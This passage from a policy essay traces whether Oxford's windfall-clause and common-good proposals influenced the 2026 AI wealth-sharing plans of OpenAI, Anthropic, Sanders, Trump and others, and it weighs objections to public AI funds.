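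A stock-market prospectus would normally describe a warrant of this size, but OpenAI had not published one by early October 2026. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had submitted a confidential draft in June and had not decided when to list. By October, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, chief executive Sam Altman had suggested that a listing was unlikely before 2027.

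OpenAI has changed how it talks about sharing the gains of AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to resist the concentration of power and made "universal prosperity" one of five principles. He expected prosperity to come mainly from cheap access to powerful AI, but said governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone could take part. He did not offer a share of OpenAI's profits or repeat the 2018 Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more conciliatory and more political than the Charter. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* keeps the mission of benefiting all of humanity and refers to distributing the technology's benefits as widely as possible.

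### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording lacks the "only", "all" and ethical ideals of Bostrom's common good principle, so there is no particular reason to think it came from him. Two of the seven founders, Clark and Amodei, had written with FHI researchers in 2018.

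Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* set out who controls it. Five trustees with no financial stake form the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If the group holding that share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

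Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes on these special matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. These rules only determine who makes decisions. Even an excellent board could still pay all the company's profits to shareholders, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out that the filing gives the company leeway on its public purpose.

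The money comes from two other promises. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and the seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their own. At the offering price, the fund's shares would be worth about $75 billion and the founders' gifts $112 billion.

The fund is the closest thing to a windfall clause that any leading AI company has announced. Once it owns the shares, no later board can decide to keep the money. Like the free shares in Forethought's joint project, it pays out on ordinary profits as well as windfalls. Ignoring tax and new shares, if Anthropic distributed all its profits, the fund would receive more than the 2020 formula would require until profits reached about $1.5 trillion a year, and less above that. The fund's shares will not vote, as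 O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested for a charity paid in shares. But non-voting shares are a sensible choice for any company that wants to give money away without giving up control, so the similarity is only weak evidence of influence.

The founders' pledge is bigger and less secure. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. American courts often enforce promises to charity, as O'Keefe and colleagues noted, but a charity would struggle to enforce a pledge that the founders had publicly reserved the right to withdraw. The pledge's value also moves with the share price, and was about $79 billion at the last private valuation, weeks before the offering.

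The founders' earlier interest in charity is a simpler explanation for this generosity than the Oxford proposals. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalled that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, shared a car and discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. Both had finished their doctorates before *Superintelligence* came out. Some of the same ideas about effective giving shaped FHI, so Anthropic and Oxford may resemble each other because they drew on a common source.

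### Google DeepMind and the missing signatures

DeepMind had closer personal ties to FHI than the other two. Bostrom spoke there in September 2014, Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote a paper with a DeepMind researcher in 2016 on safely interrupting AI systems, and Dafoe later joined the company. DeepMind's mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, is about as close to the common good principle as Anthropic's.

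Google DeepMind has no known equivalent of OpenAI's profit cap or Anthropic's fund. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns it outright, so a promise about profits would have to come from Alphabet, an ordinary shareholder-owned corporation. This is unfortunate for the Oxford proposals, because Alphabet is the only one of the three companies that already earns enough to owe anything under the windfall clause's 2020 formula.

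No company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. A company could have signed one privately, but it would gain no goodwill from a secret commitment.

Signing the windfall clause would still cost Anthropic little in cash this year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies adjusted operating profit of about $7.4 billion a year. That is a sixteenth of the level at which payments would begin under the formula, and less than a hundredth of the level that counts as a windfall.

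The cost to shareholders would be far larger, because investors now pay for the chance of enormous profits. If a tenth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, or $150 billion, came from the hope of a windfall like the one in O'Keefe and colleagues' 2060 example, the clause would take about a tenth of that, or $15 billion. Signing in 2020 would have cost shareholders much less, because no investor was then paying for a windfall near this scale.

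## Influence on governments and public policy

No government appears to have adopted a windfall clause or written the common good principle into law. In 2026, politicians and the leading AI companies proposed several other ways to share AI's wealth, some of which would move far more money than any company would owe under the 2020 formula. These proposals share some aims with the Oxford ones, but that doesn't show where the ideas came from.

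### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Under the bill, any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company, which would halve the existing owners' stakes.

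The bill would also tax later share issues, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If a company worth $200 billion raised $10 billion by selling shares, it would be worth $210 billion, and the fund would own $105 billion of that. The new investors would hold $10 billion, leaving the old private owners with $95 billion instead of the $100 billion they had before, a loss equal to half the sum raised. The tax does not apply to loans, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

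In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office based its estimate of the fund's value on share prices at the time and said that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. A 5% payout from $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the country's roughly 343 million people. But Congress would have to approve the spending, and could choose healthcare or housing instead of cash.

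It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft together earned about $424 billion before tax in their financial years ending between June 2025 and January 2026. Much of that came from advertising and office software. The fund would not own those businesses, because the bill would make mixed companies split off their AI businesses within 90 days.

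In the critical blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies typically pay dividends about a tenth as large as Sanders's plan needs. At a yield of 0.5%, the fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100 per American. It could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

Sanders justifies the levy as payment for humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, from which he argues AI companies built their products, whereas Bostrom and colleagues wanted to compensate people for a risk. Both arguments also apply to people outside the United States. A novelist in Azerbaijan whose books helped to train a model contributed as much as an American one, and the bill's preamble states that the wealth "must benefit humanity". Yet only people in the United States would receive any of it. If $350 billion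 were shared among everyone alive, each person would get about $42.

Seven commissioners would control the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would choose every name. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put directors on each company's board, to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even at the other shareholders' expense. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

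### Trump's stakes and OpenAI's 5%

President Donald Trump had already said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Prospect quotes his promise that "the public will become very rich". In 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that the plan had made little progress.

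Trump's administration has instead bought into companies one at a time. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Most of the money went on a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Intel's chief executive agreed to that deal days after Trump had called for his resignation, so he had little choice. Asked about an AI stake in an October interview with *TIME*, Trump replied "I might", as Cameron reports. On 23 November he said that he would have "loved" to own part of Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. He did not propose a way of paying the public in either remark.

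*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a more definite offer in July. According to Prospect, Altman also suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. Cameron mentions a later report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $146 per American, but nobody could spend that money until the government sold the shares or OpenAI paid dividends.

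### What the companies and Byrne proposed

OpenAI published a policy paper on 6 April (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). Its main proposal on wealth was a Public Wealth Fund to give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI and other businesses. On the page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Salvaggio thought the company was mostly advertising itself before a stock-market listing (*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, 2026).

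In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended starting with measures that slow job losses, such as insurance that tops up the pay of people forced into worse jobs. He proposed that governments add long-term income support only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. They could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to share AI's benefits among its members and help bring them to developing countries.

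Anthropic described responses to three rough levels of unemployment: 5%, 10% and "unprecedented". The American rate was 4.3% when Fortune (2026) reported on the responses. Sovereign wealth funds and basic income appear only at the unprecedented level. The detailed measures in Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) are for the United States, although the company intends the principles to apply everywhere.

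In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure or data helped to create private value. He started from what AI companies need from the state. They are queuing for electricity, and he mentions that Microsoft has been offered grid connections as late as 2033. A state that could connect a data centre five years sooner could ask for shares in return. Byrne also hoped to win over a suspicious public. He cites a May poll in which 65% of people expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be divided fairly.

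### Five differences from the windfall clause

| Proposal | Compulsory or voluntary | What companies give up | When | Who benefits | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (2020) | Voluntary to sign, then binding | Part of their profits | Mostly above 1% of gross world product | Humanity | An independent distributor |
| Sanders | Compulsory | Half of their shares | 90 days after the law passes | People in the United States | Seven commissioners, with Congress deciding the spending |
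| Trump | Negotiated under political pressure | Shares | Now, one company at a time | The American public, by unspecified means | The administration |
| OpenAI | Partly contributions from AI companies | Initial money for a fund | No profit threshold | American citizens | A national fund |
| Amodei | Compulsory | Taxes on companies or investors | After large, lasting job losses | Mainly each country's own workers | Governments |
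| Byrne | A price for public help | A share of the gains | When the state provides something scarce | The British public | A permanent public fund |

Sanders's levy and the windfall clause differ most in when they would take effect. A company would face the levy once its AI sales passed $200 million, while the windfall threshold in 2026 is $1.2 trillion of profit. Under the 2020 formula, the five companies that passed the lowest threshold would together owe about $1.5 billion a year, less than half a percent of Sanders's planned payout.

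Anthropic's threshold is also meant for an extreme case, but it is based on harm to workers instead of a company's earnings. If several companies sold nearly identical AI at low prices, unemployment could reach 15% without any of them earning a windfall, so Anthropic's policies would provide support but the windfall clause would require no payments. If one company earned 2% of world output while nearly everybody kept their jobs, only the clause would apply.

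Sanders and Trump would also use public ownership to gain power over companies, whereas the 2020 windfall clause report suggested giving the distributor only non-voting shares. Voting power is one of Sanders's two main aims, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

### How a phrase reached the Senate

The Sanders bill meets only one of the four tests for Oxford influence, which is that it came after the Oxford proposals. Its preamble cites the state funds of Texas and Alaska and statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, but no Oxford research.

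In July 2025 Matrice Jacobine (2025) posted on LessWrong the abstract of *Lead, Own, Share*, a paper about sovereign wealth funds. The abstract contains the phrase "distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". Three months later, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) quoted the phrase in a list of ideas for a future with dramatic job losses. Sanders's bill then quoted it as something that Anthropic "has proposed", although the company had written that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

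A phrase took eleven months to get from a forum popular with AI safety researchers into a Senate bill. This is the best-documented route from that community to any of the 2026 proposals, but it does not start from the windfall clause. The abstract compares AI with natural resources and earlier periods of state-led development, and does not mention a donation contract.

Anthropic's list has a more direct link to Oxford's successors because it includes a scheme by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who also worked on GovAI's benefit-sharing report, to retrain and support workers displaced by automation. The scheme could start at about $700 million a year. If it had to grow, it could draw on a tax on the AI revenue of companies above a very high market value. Like the windfall clause, the tax would apply only to the most successful companies, but the money would help displaced workers rather than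 humanity as a whole.

### People who moved between Oxford and policy

In his essay, Amodei thanks several people with Oxford ties for comments on a draft, including Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote both the vector field paper and the windfall report, Nick Beckstead, a former FHI researcher, and Jason Matheny, who worked at Oxford before he became an American intelligence official. Their comments are unpublished and may have been about other subjects of the essay, such as weapons or export controls, rather than sharing the gains of AI.

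Some of Amodei's reasoning is close to that of the vector field paper. He argues that governments have had to weigh equality against growth, and that powerful AI could make growth so easy that sharing the gains becomes the main problem. This is a claim about how people with different politics should shift their views in new circumstances. He also proposes that anyone facing a government penalty should have access to AI as capable as the government's. Bostrom and colleagues had suggested something similar for people facing a super-persuader. Amodei does not name the paper and could have reached either idea independently.

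Other researchers moved into or near government. Jade Leung, another co-author of the windfall report, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and in 2025 the prime minister's adviser on AI. Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary. These careers brought Oxford's ideas a level of attention that few academic proposals get. They are not evidence of what anyone said about sharing wealth, however, and advice given in meetings or committee hearings would not appear in a bill's preamble.

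Economists have also continued to discuss the clause. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes work by Anton Korinek that assesses windfall clauses alongside sovereign wealth funds and taxes on robots and computing power. Korinek has led GovAI's economics research and advises Anthropic on economics.

### The United Nations and older promises to share

International organisations discuss AI's benefits mostly as a development issue. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on giving poorer countries better access to AI and helping them build skills. That September an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended a global fund to provide computing power, data and training to countries that lack them. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology, governments responded by asking the secretary-general to propose options for voluntary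 financing.

This fund would be voluntary, like the windfall clause, and would also help people outside the leading AI countries. But it would not depend on enormous profits, and it would mostly give people the means to use AI rather than income. It is therefore closer to GovAI's options for benefit sharing than to a contract with one company.

Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sat on the advisory body, and his institute had helped fund the windfall research. This personal link is weak, since he was one of 39 members, and it is unclear whether the body considered any of the Oxford proposals.

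The UN had much older sources for the idea. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave everyone a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits" in 1948. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Under its Article 82, countries that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore must pay part of the value to be shared among member states. They owe nothing for the first five years at a site and 1% in the sixth, rising by one point a year to 7%.

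Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea closely resembles the windfall clause, because states agreed to a schedule of rising rates before anyone had much to pay. It also suggests that such promises can take a long time to produce money. As of 2024, more than four decades after the convention was signed, no country had made a payment under the article.

### Influence or independent invention

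The case for indirect influence is that Oxford helped make the subject respectable. In 2014 few people outside a small community discussed how to divide the gains from machines that could do almost all work. FHI researchers supplied terms for discussing the question and a worked example, and trained people who later advised companies and governments. By 2026, the heads of the companies most likely to earn a windfall were proposing to share one. O'Keefe was working at OpenAI on what to do with such a surplus at least a year before Altman published a plan to tax large companies in shares. This pattern of shared people without citations is what one would expect if the ideas spread through conversations.

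The same pattern would appear if Oxford had contributed nothing, because politicians had good models elsewhere. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since 1976 and paid residents from it since 1982, and Norway set up its much larger oil fund in 1990. In October 2019, three months before the windfall report appeared, Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign proposed that large companies give workers 2% of their stock each year until the workers owned 20%. Sweden's trade unions had wanted something similar in the 1970s.

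The other proposals have equally plausible sources. Altman was funding research on basic income in 2016, and in 2021 he proposed an "American Equity Fund" that would collect 2.5% of large companies' value each year in shares. Byrne's plan extends an existing British AI fund. In *Our Common Wealth*, IPPR, a think tank close to his party, had already proposed a citizens' fund with a dividend for young people. Joseph Blasi, who advocates Alaskan-style funds for AI in ImpactAlpha's *Give workers a stake in AI's upside*, came to the idea from decades of research on employee ownership.

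Sanders, Trump and Byrne probably developed their proposals independently of the Oxford work. A borrowed idea usually keeps some unusual feature, as the Asilomar principle kept Bostrom's phrase about ethical ideals. None of the three politicians adopted the windfall clause's unusual features, which are its private contract, its threshold tied to world output and its worldwide recipients. Oxford may have had a modest influence on Amodei's essay and the company lists, which people and citations link to its work.

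### Objections to public funds

A government that owns part of an AI company may go easy on it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, speaking to CBS News, compared the state in that position to a referee with a stake in the teams. Prospect suspects that Altman would consider giving up 5% of OpenAI a bargain if it protected him from regulation. It adds that Norway, whose public finances depend on oil, still licenses drilling in the Arctic.

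The US government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, since the 21% corporate tax gives it a share of their taxable profits. But the tax does not give it a reason to favor one company over another. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argues that a well-designed fund can keep regulation and ownership separate, and cites examples from South Korea and Singapore. Norway reduces the conflict of interest by investing its oil fund abroad, in thousands of companies that it mostly does not regulate, but an American fund that owned half of the American AI industry could not do this.

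The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, objects that a single owner with directors on every board would lead rival companies to act alike. Sanders's bill would forbid the commissioners to coordinate competitors and require them to publish their votes at least quarterly. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when every director has the same goals.

This objection is weaker when it comes to safety. An owner with half of every company would hardly care which one won the race, and could vote for all of them to test more carefully. Antitrust law exists to stop owners from using such a position to raise prices, so a safety exemption would need clear limits.

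AI shares might also be overvalued. Prospect points out that Nvidia invests in AI companies that then buy its chips, which makes the industry's real earnings hard to judge. Economists have warned Trump that a government with a budget deficit would have to borrow to buy shares. Under Sanders's plan, the Treasury would receive the shares for nothing, so neither problem would cost it much. But families could come to rely on the payments, which would halve if share prices halved.

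Public funds may also be too small to make up for lost wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and the $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of that. His fund would hold about $20,400 per American, compared with over $390,000 per citizen in Norway and roughly $120,000 per resident in Alaska. Alaska pays each resident only $1,200 in 2026, partly because its fund also supports the state budget. But if AI displaced workers on a large scale, the companies would probably be worth far more. A tenfold rise in the value of Sanders's fund would allow payments of about $10,000 a person.

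Governments must also choose between paying people now and building up the fund. In the model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), returning the revenue to households lowers inequality the most but leaves the state with no savings, while saving it builds a public stake but reduces inequality less in the near term. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many such policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* and conclude that giving everybody capital, or funding a basic income with taxes on capital, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

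Politicians can also redirect the money. Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, and Congress would have at least as much freedom to cut payments under Sanders's bill. The windfall clause has an advantage over a national fund because a legislature would find it harder to take money from a distributor with a contractual claim.

The Oxford researchers' most serious objection would be that these funds benefit only residents of the countries that set them up. About 96% of humanity would get nothing from Sanders's fund. Other countries could set up their own funds, but the shares they would most want are in US companies, and Congress would already have taken half of those shares. They could buy some of the rest, as Bostrom suggested, or charge AI companies for power and land, as Byrne would. Countries with no savings and nothing that AI companies want to buy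 could do neither.
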